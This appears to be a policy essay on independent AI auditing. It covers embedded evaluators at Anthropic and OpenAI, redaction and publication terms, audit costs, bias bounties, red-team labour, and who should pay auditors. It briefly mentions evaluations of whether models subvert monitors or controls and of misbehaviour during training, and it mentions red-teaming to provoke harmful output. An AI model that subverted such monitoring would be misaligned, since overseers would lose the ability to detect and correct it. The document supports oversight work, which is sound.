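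OpenAI gives each group the access it thinks the assessment needs. Apollo will test four claims about whether models try to subvert their controls and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. The two have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers make improvements, though it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The table compares the three agreements whose terms are clearest.

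| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is admitted | Six staff | Six staff | A METR team |
| What they can see | Internal tools and systems, with employee-like access | At first, selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and staff who can explain them | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run |
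| For how long | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | One training run in the first phase |
| Who chooses the questions | Amodei's pledge sets broad tasks, such as checking that the company keeps its safety commitments | The agreement sets four claims to test | METR sets its priorities within the chosen run |
| Who can redact or delay | Anthropic can redact non-public information but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information and for a delay | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

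OpenAI offers access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", which Mowshowitz rightly considers less than Altman promised. Limited access may be enough to test four specific claims, but it is more of a handicap when a result gives the evaluator reason to examine a system outside that access, because the evaluator then has to ask OpenAI for permission.

### Control over publication

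Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) quotes two unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals.

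One of these people said the parties had discussed both having company staff observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Observation could defeat one purpose of embedding, since engineers are less likely to admit mistakes in front of a colleague.

Reuters described negotiating positions rather than final terms. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that two days after the story, Anthropic announced that METR could publish its conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions.

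METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its right to make redactions and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

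That reason is plausible, because a rival would want to know exactly how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research, and a reader needs much the same information to judge the risk. Another of Reuters' sources said that this kind of overlap leads to arguments and redactions. The overlap should cause less trouble in other audits, such as one that checks whether employees can switch off a safety monitor.

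METR's terms allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether its findings depended on that material. Its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. These older terms gave the company more power than later ones, but it removed nothing. The review was based solely on the company's internal risk report, so it probably contained fewer secrets. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator's freedom, because a company has less to remove when the evaluator has seen little.

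### The evaluators' own conditions

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Joy Buolamwini and Rumman Chowdhury, as well as staff of METR and Transluce. The letter sets five conditions:

- evaluators are independent of the company, keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings;
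- each company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them report disagreements;
- evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board;
- evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding;
- evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, except to data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

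Both companies have admitted or engaged several organisations, and METR has already reported a disagreement with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to the forum's condition on access, but OpenAI's agreements do not. It is less clear whether Anthropic met the condition on publication. The forum allows a time-limited redaction process to protect "critical interests in intellectual property", privacy, security or public safety. Some of Anthropic's redactions would probably qualify, so a company could meet this condition and still withhold most of the evidence behind a finding.

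Apollo has published more specific principles for its work at OpenAI. It will issue two reports, each stating its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

Under another rule, Apollo can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a safety monitor was off for two weeks, but no record shows this. If OpenAI declines to attest to it, Apollo cannot publish what the engineer said, but it can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

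The rule helps prevent Apollo from publishing one employee's mistake as fact. But it applies even to information that isn't secret, so it goes beyond the redactions the forum accepts. It also covers the kind of information that outside evaluators have the most trouble getting.

Under all of the agreements, the company can take back any power it gives evaluators. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot do for Anthropic what a regulator does for a bank, partly because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. This is the main weakness in Amodei's comparison, because bank supervisors have legal powers and a bank cannot dismiss them if it dislikes their conclusions.

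### What METR learned from its access

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states a common objection in its title. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can do no more than an auditor with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team held about 15 interviews at Anthropic and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, starting a month before Amodei's pledge.

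METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main measure was an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. After eleven weeks inside the company, METR still had a wide range of possible answers, and it reports that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence.

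But access did show METR how close to two Anthropic's private estimate of the speed-up from AI was, which outsiders could not have known. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. The unpublished version that METR read was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate.

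In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. She writes that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that the field has no settled way to measure the risk. If evaluators publish only a verdict, she adds, outsiders cannot tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. METR's November report only partly met this standard, because readers can examine the index but not most of the evidence that METR considered more informative.

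### Displacement and dependence

The forum's letter says that embedded evaluations should complement wider access for independent researchers, not replace it. There is no clear evidence yet that any company has cut outside access because it admitted embedded evaluators, and companies restricted access long before 2026. But a company that turns away a university team can now say that METR is already checking its models.

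OpenAI's first embedded assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. METR, too, mostly checks for problems other than discrimination against users. An evaluator who studies whether a model subverts its monitors is unlikely to discover that it gives women worse career advice. The reporters, unions and campaign groups whose audits exposed problems with scoring systems and drivers' pay would still need their own access.

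Embedding evaluators also takes up scarce expertise. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. Anthropic took six people from METR, and if each of the six companies due to hire auditors admitted as many, they would need 36. Under the restriction Reuters described, none of these people could work at two companies at once. They would also have less time for work that doesn't require a company's invitation. For example, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* records that the organization tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025 with no company involvement.

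People who work inside a company may also become reluctant to criticise it. Chiodo predicts that evaluators will go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and start to see them as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". METR had such ties before Anthropic's announcement. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR might have to decline the work under the standards for financial auditors.

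METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold and its statement about the redactions are evidence against METR having already been captured. But METR agreed with the company on the larger question of whether the risk was low, and outsiders who cannot see most of the evidence can't easily tell honest agreement from deference. Having two groups study the same question separately would partly address this problem. Apollo and METR will both look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's training, so readers may be able to compare some of their results.

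### Audit cards

A reader who sees only the finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled would not know how METR reached it or what Anthropic removed. *Audit Cards*, the 2025 paper by Staufer and colleagues, proposes that each evaluation report state this kind of context under six headings. The researchers found that most existing reports left out important details, such as the evaluators' conflicts of interest and the access they had. A short card for METR's assessment might look like this:

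| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Auditor | METR, a non-profit that took no payment but used free computing credits from Anthropic; some staff have social ties to AI company employees |
| Scope | How much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026 |
| Method | About 15 interviews and analysis of internal data |
| Access to resources | Two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, with the private version of the company's risk report |
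| Integrity of the process | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Review | Readers can check the published evidence, and METR lists the important evidence it could not discuss |

A card cannot make a weak audit stronger, and its accuracy depends on the evaluator's honesty. The card would be more useful if the evaluator published the scope and terms of access before starting work and recorded every later change. Readers could then see whether the company had widened access, as OpenAI did during the August investigation, or narrowed the questions after an awkward finding.

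## Unpaid audit work and who can afford it

METR took no fee from Anthropic or OpenAI, but its staff still needed salaries. "Unpaid" audit work often means only that the audited company does not pay. The cost then falls on the auditor's employer or donors, on volunteers, or on the people the system affects.

### Who bears the cost

When a newsroom, university or charity runs an audit, its staff usually draw their ordinary salaries. The money comes from readers, donors, taxpayers or students, and the organisation gives up other work its staff could have done. ProPublica's reporters, for example, checked 400 of their matched COMPAS records. If each check took ten minutes, that step alone would have taken about 67 hours.

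Volunteers cover the cost of their audits themselves. In 2020 many Twitter users complained that the site's tool for cropping photographs was racially biased. Twitter then studied the tool, partly retired it, and in 2021 offered prizes for finding further faults. Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025) report in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* that the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, criticised Twitter for neither recognising nor rewarding the users who had first raised the problem.

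People affected by a system may give up privacy as well as time. The Colorado drivers who shared their pay records had worried that Uber might close their accounts. Home-care patients supplied details of their health for the Missouri audit's 1,200 assessments, which would have taken 1,200 hours of nursing time if each lasted an hour. Kucenko and colleagues also describe a workshop on bias against queer people, where one concern was that reporting a harm could reveal someone's identity against their will.

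### What an audit costs

An auditor needs about 1,560 applications per group to detect the five-point gap in the hiring example. If it takes ten minutes to prepare and submit each application and record the result, the 3,120 applications for both groups take 520 hours, or thirteen 40-hour weeks for one person, before any analysis or legal advice. At $30 an hour, the wages come to $15,600. A volunteer who gave five hours every weekend would need two years, and the company would probably have changed the tool by then.

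Narrower questions take less work to answer. The paired test needs about 160 pairs (320 applications) and takes 53 hours, but it misses indirect bias. Detecting a two-point gap takes about 19,600 applications and more than 80 weeks. Lack of money can therefore narrow an audit even when the company has set no limits.

Automation can remove most of this labour. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) sent 16,564 queries to eight language models in about nine hours for $5.35. At that average price, 3,120 queries would cost about a dollar. The paper's conclusion that rigorous evaluation does not need a large computing budget is fair for short queries to cheap models. But the $5.35 excludes the researchers' time, and the method does not work on a hiring website that blocks automated applications.

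Longer tasks and more expensive models quickly raise the cost of an audit. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimated that, at April 2025 prices, running the hardest level of GAIA, a test for AI assistants, would cost $9.37 with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and $1,265.02 with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, about 135 times as much. Those prices are out of date, but an auditor on a small budget still has a reason to test cheap models, whether or not they most need an audit.

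Falling computing costs haven't solved the problem either. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of any given level of performance had dropped sharply, while the cost of running a benchmark had stayed flat or risen. This is presumably because testers want results for the newest models. The paper argues that this cost shuts out independent and academic groups and has helped private testing firms such as Artificial Analysis to grow.

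Using AI to run the audit can cost far more. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) tested ways of making automated audits look more like ordinary use. Producing the results for one method cost about $160,000 in model fees at list prices, and for another about $44,000. These sums cover developing and comparing methods, so a single audit would cost less, but they exclude runs whose results did not appear in the paper.

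Researchers who audit how a platform delivers advertisements usually have to pay the platform to run some. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) reports that an earlier study of political advertising on Facebook cost up to $13,000, and suggests that platforms should give auditors a discount. A discount would help small groups, but a platform that knows which customers are auditors could treat their advertisements differently.

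### METR's computing credits

Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to investigate the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. That is about $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts they obtained, and about 30 times the top estimate for the Facebook study. Most of the expense probably came from having AI agents read such long transcripts.

METR's policy forbids payment for such work but allows credits. The distinction is reasonable, because METR can't use credits to pay salaries and so has less to gain from pleasing OpenAI. The credits probably also cost OpenAI less than $400,000, because it doesn't pay its own list prices. But the investigators still depended on OpenAI for both the evidence and the means to analyse it.

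Few other groups could have done the same work. Many universities and charities could not spend $400,000 on one investigation. That sum would employ four researchers for a year at $100,000 each. A rich newspaper might have had the money, but it could not have bought the transcripts or the unusually high usage limits. The investigators also had to be free to return to OpenAI's offices twice in August at short notice.

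Apollo Research and Transluce probably had the skills, since OpenAI admitted both as evaluators in November. A university team might also have done the work if OpenAI had offered it the same credits and access. Free credits can therefore let poorer groups do expensive work, but only if the company chooses them.

### The work behind a user's report

Volunteers are hard to pay fairly because much of their work leaves no record. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where ordinary users look for harmful stereotypes in AI-generated pictures. A user can compare the results of two prompts and report what looks wrong, why it is harmful and to whom. One participant thought the pictures of "Pakistani people" looked fine until they saw that those of "Indian people" were of much better quality.

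Forty-five students at an American university used the site to test the image generator Stable Diffusion for 40 minutes each and filed 164 reports. On average, they explored about five sets of prompts for every report. Some students who searched a lot but filed few reports produced findings that industry specialists considered unusually valuable.

The researchers showed the results to ten people who evaluate generative AI for a living. Eight questioned how to define a user's "productivity" and "skill". One thought it unfair to pay only for reports, but did not want to pay people who pretended to explore.

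Suppose two people each spend 40 minutes trying 20 sets of prompts. The first files five reports of familiar stereotypes, and the second files one report of a problem nobody had noticed. At $3 a report, the first earns $15 and the second $3. They would earn the same at an hourly rate, but so would someone who left the page open without doing any work.

One specialist suggested a bonus for covering neglected subjects, which might have helped because race and gender made up 69% of the labels that students used for affected groups. Paying only for reports that other people confirm would be riskier. When 84 online workers checked the students' reports, a majority sometimes could not see a harm that every member of the research team understood. Deng and colleagues suspect that some of these reports came from people whose group was poorly represented among the checkers.

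The researchers chose students partly to avoid burdening marginalised communities with an early version of the site. The study therefore shows how much unseen work can go into a report, but not what people harmed by such systems would consider fair pay.

### Prizes for finding bias

A bias bounty offers money to outsiders who find bias in an AI system, much as companies reward hackers for reporting security flaws. Kucenko and colleagues searched for such programmes in November 2024 and found only five, all run by American organisations.

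| Programme | Who could enter | What entrants worked on | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | Anyone with an account on the security platform HackerOne | Twitter's image-cropping model and code | $7,000 |
| Bias Buccaneers, 2022 | No known restrictions | 15,000 artificial images of faces | $16,000 |
| US Department of Defense, 2024 | Members of the public in the United States | An open-source language model | $24,000 |
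| Bugcrowd, 2024 | Security researchers the company trusts | Its clients' language models | Depends on the bias found |
| Humane Intelligence, 2024 | Anyone, though one contest required entrants to be 18 and sign a waiver | Datasets | $9,900 to $10,000 per contest |

Twitter gave five entrants a total of $7,000 in prizes, and about 25 others received nothing. If all 30 had worked a 40-hour week, the money would have averaged less than $6 an hour, below the American federal minimum wage. The Department of Defense divided its money among more people. Its top three prizes totaled $16,000, which left enough to pay $250 each to 32 people who passed the qualifying stage.

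Most winners had backgrounds in computing, engineering or other quantitative fields, although four of the five programmes were open to the public. Twitter required entrants to submit code. The Department of Defense did not require coding experience, but a security professional won first prize. In one Humane Intelligence contest, on choosing sites for planting trees in India, people could enter an essay instead of a model, and the winners included people with a background in ecology. A list of winners cannot show whether people without technical training entered and lost or never entered.

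Twitter's scoring also gave more points for harms that affected more users. The Algorithmic Justice League pointed out that this discourages people from looking for bias against small groups, such as trans people.

Companies have shown little interest in bounties. The research firm Forrester predicted that many large companies would offer them in 2022, but Kucenko and colleagues found that Twitter was still the only company to have run one on its own AI tool. Their search covered only material in English, so it may have missed programmes elsewhere or any that began later. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch argued that security bounties pay better because companies have clear financial and legal reasons to fix security flaws, whereas the people harmed by bias are often not paying customers.

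### Volunteers and contractors on red teams

Red-teaming means testing an AI system by acting as an adversary, for example by trying to make a chatbot produce hate speech. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes several groups who do this work on very different terms. Employees have secure salaries, but may not be able to refuse the work or speak about it publicly. Outside experts may receive credits, job opportunities or prestige instead of money. OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts before it released GPT-4.

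Companies also send the work to contractors, often overseas. For an early project, Anthropic recruited several hundred untrained online workers and told them to make its model behave badly. At the hacking conference DEF CON in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers tested leading language models. If each gave one hour, together they did about as much work as one full-time employee does in a year. The organisers made the event accessible to beginners, and even children, so it reached people a company's own team would have missed.

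The work can be distressing, because a tester may have to think like a harasser or a child abuser and then read what the model writes. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) points out that many red-teamers work on short contracts, so they don't get mental-health benefits from an employer. Volunteers get whatever support the organisers provide. Nobody used the on-call therapists at DEF CON, which the organisers took as a sign that the event was safe. Gillespie and colleagues reply that people may avoid therapists because of stigma or because they don't know help is available.

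There is little direct research on how red-teaming affects people. In their essay, Gillespie and three colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft Research, call for empirical studies. They rely heavily on the experience of social-media moderators, some of whom developed post-traumatic stress disorder. The comparison is plausible, but moderators may see far more disturbing material, and for longer, than someone who volunteers for an afternoon.

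People invited to test a model for stereotypes about their own group may notice things that other testers miss, but they also have to read insults aimed at people like themselves. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) recommends treating these testers as "experts by experience" rather than as interchangeable online workers. It warns that companies could otherwise take a community's knowledge without protecting or crediting the people who supplied it.

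### Who is missing from auditing

Of the 152 people who answered the survey for *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 124 were in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union. The researchers received one response each from auditors in Africa, Asia and South America, and none from Australia. They sent invitations in English and did not search systematically in every region, so these numbers partly reflect whom they contacted. Evaluators also work elsewhere, as the later study of twelve African projects shows.

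The evidence is better on which systems get audited. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed 176 peer-reviewed audits of online platforms and found that they concentrated on a few platforms, Western countries (particularly the United States) and English-language material. A platform could therefore treat speakers of Amharic or Bengali badly without any published audit showing it, even if dozens of audits had examined its English service.

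Neither study shows how much of this imbalance is due to money. A $1,265 test takes a larger share of the budget in a country where salaries are lower, but researchers there may also lack accounts, data or legal protection, or publish in places that an English-language search misses. The 2022 survey did not collect data on auditors' race, sex or other personal characteristics, and it could not count people who never started auditing because they couldn't afford to.

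#### Why outsiders rarely repeat an audit

If a company updates its hiring tool every three months, repeating the 520-hour test after each update takes 2,080 hours a year, which is a full-time job without holidays. An academic who spent the year this way might have only one publishable result, and a newspaper is unlikely to run the same story four times.

Terzis and colleagues argue that this kind of auditing is hard to sustain because job incentives soon lead academics and journalists to other problems, though they do not measure how often this happens. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did repeat its ChatGPT test in 2025, but it had a new model to write about. Monitoring a system that has not been in the news is harder to justify to an editor or a donor, even though an unannounced change could do just as much harm.

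#### When auditing organisations shrink

Birhane and colleagues judged that audits by journalists had more impact than those in any other field they examined. One investigation led to the scrapping of a liver transplant allocation algorithm that had favoured rich patients in cities. The study looked at ProPublica and The Markup, two of the most prominent newsrooms doing this work, so the typical newspaper audit probably has less impact. But the finding suggests that losing even one specialist newsroom could matter.

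Several organisations have shrunk or lost their independence. The Markup became part of CalMatters, a larger non-profit newsroom, in 2024. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied abuse on social media, lost most of its staff the same year. Stanford denied that it had dismantled the group because of outside pressure, but said that its founding grants were running out. Twitter laid off almost all of the team behind its bias bounty in 2022. Kucenko and colleagues found no further contests run by Bias Buccaneers, which some of the same people had founded, and its website was offline when they looked.

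These cases show that auditing groups can be fragile, but not that the whole field is shrinking. The Markup still had the support of a newsroom after the merger, and evaluators such as METR have grown, though they rarely study the systems that reporters investigate.

### The case for refusing the company's money

An auditor who takes no money from the auditee can ask unwelcome questions and publish the answers without risking a fee. There is good evidence from other fields that payment affects results. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the firms they inspected. They also cite research showing that car owners who can choose their inspector tend to pick a lenient one.

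The auditors in that trial were still paid. The result is a reason for auditees not to pay their auditors, but not a reason for auditors to work unpaid. Wilson and colleagues made a similar point in defence of their paid audit of pymetrics.

There is a separate argument for leaving some volunteers unpaid. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) warns that badly designed rewards could make users less spontaneous or weaken their own reasons for looking for problems. Someone who reports a racist picture out of anger may not want $3 for it, and small payments could attract people who file as many reports as possible. The argument is more convincing for a user who posts one complaint than for someone a company asks to spend a week testing its product.

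Auditors who refuse money from the organization they audit can still be influenced in other ways. A charity may avoid questions that would upset a major donor, and a university may take other grants from the company that one of its researchers is auditing. Volunteers have no fee to lose, but those with savings or a secure job can keep going much longer than a driver who loses income for every hour spent collecting records.

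## Who should pay the auditor

Most auditors need a salary, and whoever controls the money can influence them by deciding whom to hire and rehire. Taking this power away from the audited company gives it to someone else, such as a donor or a government, with interests of their own.

### The company chooses and pays

Six AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, so they will be paying their own auditors. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

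An auditor who wants more work from a client has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee is fixed in advance. Suppose an auditor earns $500,000 from one audit and hopes to do four more for the same company at the same fee. If a critical report lowers the chance of getting that work from 90% to 40%, the auditor loses $1 million in expected fees, twice what the first audit paid. The AI Evaluator Forum bars payment that depends on findings, but this does not remove the incentive to be lenient in order to win future work.

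Raji and colleagues found the same problem in many other fields. Emissions-testing stations with more chances to sell customers other services passed more cars that exceeded the limits. The energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen for consulting as well as auditing, and many people blame Andersen's fear of losing such a client for accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were also more lenient with sites they had inspected before.

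Many American industries let companies choose and pay their inspectors but add safeguards that AI auditing mostly lacks, as these examples from Raji and colleagues' survey show.

| What auditors inspect | Who chooses and pays them | Accreditation required | Rotation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial statements | The company | Yes | Yes |
| Greenhouse gas reports in California | The company | Yes | Yes |
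| Children's products | The company | Yes | No |
| Organic food | The company | Yes | No |
| Nursing homes | The regulator, using public inspectors | No | No |
| Clinical trials | The regulator, using public inspectors | No | No |

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends similar safeguards for AI. Lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team should disclose any they hold. The paper does not exclude all shareholders because so many experts own shares in AI companies that too few auditors might remain. It also recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, public registers of financial ties, and limits on selling the client other services. OpenAI has adopted some of these safeguards and lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its rules for embedded assessors.

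Another recommendation is that no single client should provide a large share of an auditor's income. Other professions set the warning level at 10% or 15% of annual fees. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the White House agreement, and charged them equally, would get almost 17% of its fees from each. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that the limit for AI may have to be higher, though auditors could also take on smaller companies as clients.

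Having the company pay does make expensive audits possible. *Frontier AI Auditing* very roughly estimates that a basic audit of a leading AI company costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that one lasting several months and relying less on the company's statements costs $1 million or more. Consultancies and specialist evaluators can do these audits if a client pays. A newspaper or a drivers' union can't take the company's money without becoming a second party, and a company would rarely hire them anyway.

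### The company pays, but someone else chooses

If a neutral body assigns the auditor, a company can't reward a lenient one with more work. In England, for example, a company set up by local councils' own association appointed auditors for most councils from 2018, and the councils paid the fees. The arrangement didn't guarantee enough auditors, and in 2023 almost every council missed the deadline for its audited accounts.

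The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors, assign them to audits and finance the system through an industry fee. Small auditors could get work without a sales team or contacts at an AI company, as long as they could afford accreditation.

Because paying the fee would be voluntary, a company that fears what an audit will find could stay out, unless the government made participation a condition of something the company wanted, such as a public contract. Assigned auditors may also have less reason to work hard if they keep getting assignments however well they perform. The clearinghouse would have to check their work, for example by having a second auditor repeat part of it.

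Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a more market-based plan. The government would set safety standards, and companies would opt in to verification by competing, licensed organisations. Licensing could keep out incompetent verifiers, but if companies choose their own verifier, they can still look for the most lenient one, as car owners tend to do when choosing an inspector.

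### Donors pay

The evaluator METR takes free computing credits from AI companies but no money, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its money comes from foundations, wealthy individuals and pooled charitable funds, with some from the British government's AI Security Institute and from a small contract with the European AI Office.

METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative run by the conference organiser TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) says the grant would pay for methods of testing autonomous AI. In August 2026 METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months. That would pay for many audits, but few evaluators can raise that much.

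METR's rule on donations used to be looser. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to gifts from AI company employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as the gifts made up less than half of its funding. She named those gifts and free access to models as conflicting incentives. METR no longer accepts such gifts but still gets free access to models. She also wrote that fundraising limited METR's hiring, because pay at AI companies was rising rapidly.

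Donors have their own priorities. Much of the money for research on catastrophic risks from AI comes from people connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. An evaluator who depends on these donors has a reason to study loss of control over AI rather than biased hiring tools. The same concern applies to newsrooms. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reports that a non-profit close to the AI safety movement is funding coverage of AI. The money could support investigations that newspapers can't afford, but editors would need to keep control of the subjects and findings.

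#### The dispute over evaluators' ties

Some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the leading AI companies, according to the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Critics have also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR.

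METR replied that it takes no money from frontier AI companies, and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at these companies are well placed to evaluate models. These are fair points about fees, timing and skill, but they don't address the concern about friendships and future jobs. Turning to commercial firms would bring back a different conflict, since firms like Booz Allen, a contractor Curi mentions, evaluate AI for paying clients.

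Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, criticises the organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum more broadly. He describes a pattern in which billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspected oil companies. He also quotes METR's own test for a conflict of interest: whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

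His map of these ties shows why people might distrust the evaluators, but it doesn't show that anyone changed a finding. It is also unclear which way any bias would run. A donor with shares in an AI company might prefer a reassuring report, while one who fears a catastrophe might welcome an alarming one. Bak-Coleman would reply that motives don't matter, because an evaluator also needs the public to see it as independent. By that standard, METR would gain from attracting more donors with no stake in AI and no connection to effective altruism. Several of the foundations that fund it, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, already have much broader interests.

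### The government pays or does the work

A public inspector doesn't need the company's approval for the next assignment, and a law can give the inspector access that the company can't withdraw. Britain's AI Security Institute is the largest example in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts the institute's budget at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has launched a programme that tests models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Developers can't train a model to pass a test if they can't see the test data.

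Government testers can still leave out important tests. NIST tested facial recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It measured them in 2019, after the *Gender Shades* audit, and found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Publicly funded inspectors can also be inconsistent. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, although training and peer review improved their accuracy.

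Politicians can also put pressure on government auditors. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have left American agencies more exposed to partisan influence, which is one reason it wants private auditors to do the testing. Governments themselves use many of the systems that have caused the most concern, including welfare-fraud models and scores that predict reoffending. An official who audits another department's algorithm may face the same pressure as a company's internal auditor.

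Governments could instead give grants to universities, charities and small newsrooms and let them choose which systems to audit. These groups could then do audits that no company would commission. A grant would not give them access to a private company's system, so they would still need a legal right to data or a way to test the system from outside.

### An industry levy

A levy makes companies pay into a common fund that chooses and pays the auditors. The best evidence for this approach is the trial mentioned earlier, which the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat. Environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund. But the researchers also assigned auditors to factories at random and had others recheck some of the readings, so the trial supports the three changes together and can't show how much of the improvement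 came from the payment alone.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading AI companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels the paper uses, each company would pay about $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund and rotate assessors so that none stayed with one company for too long. The proposal's historical model is the German inspection association TÜV. After a boiler explosion killed a brewery worker in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded the first such association to inspect and insure boilers.

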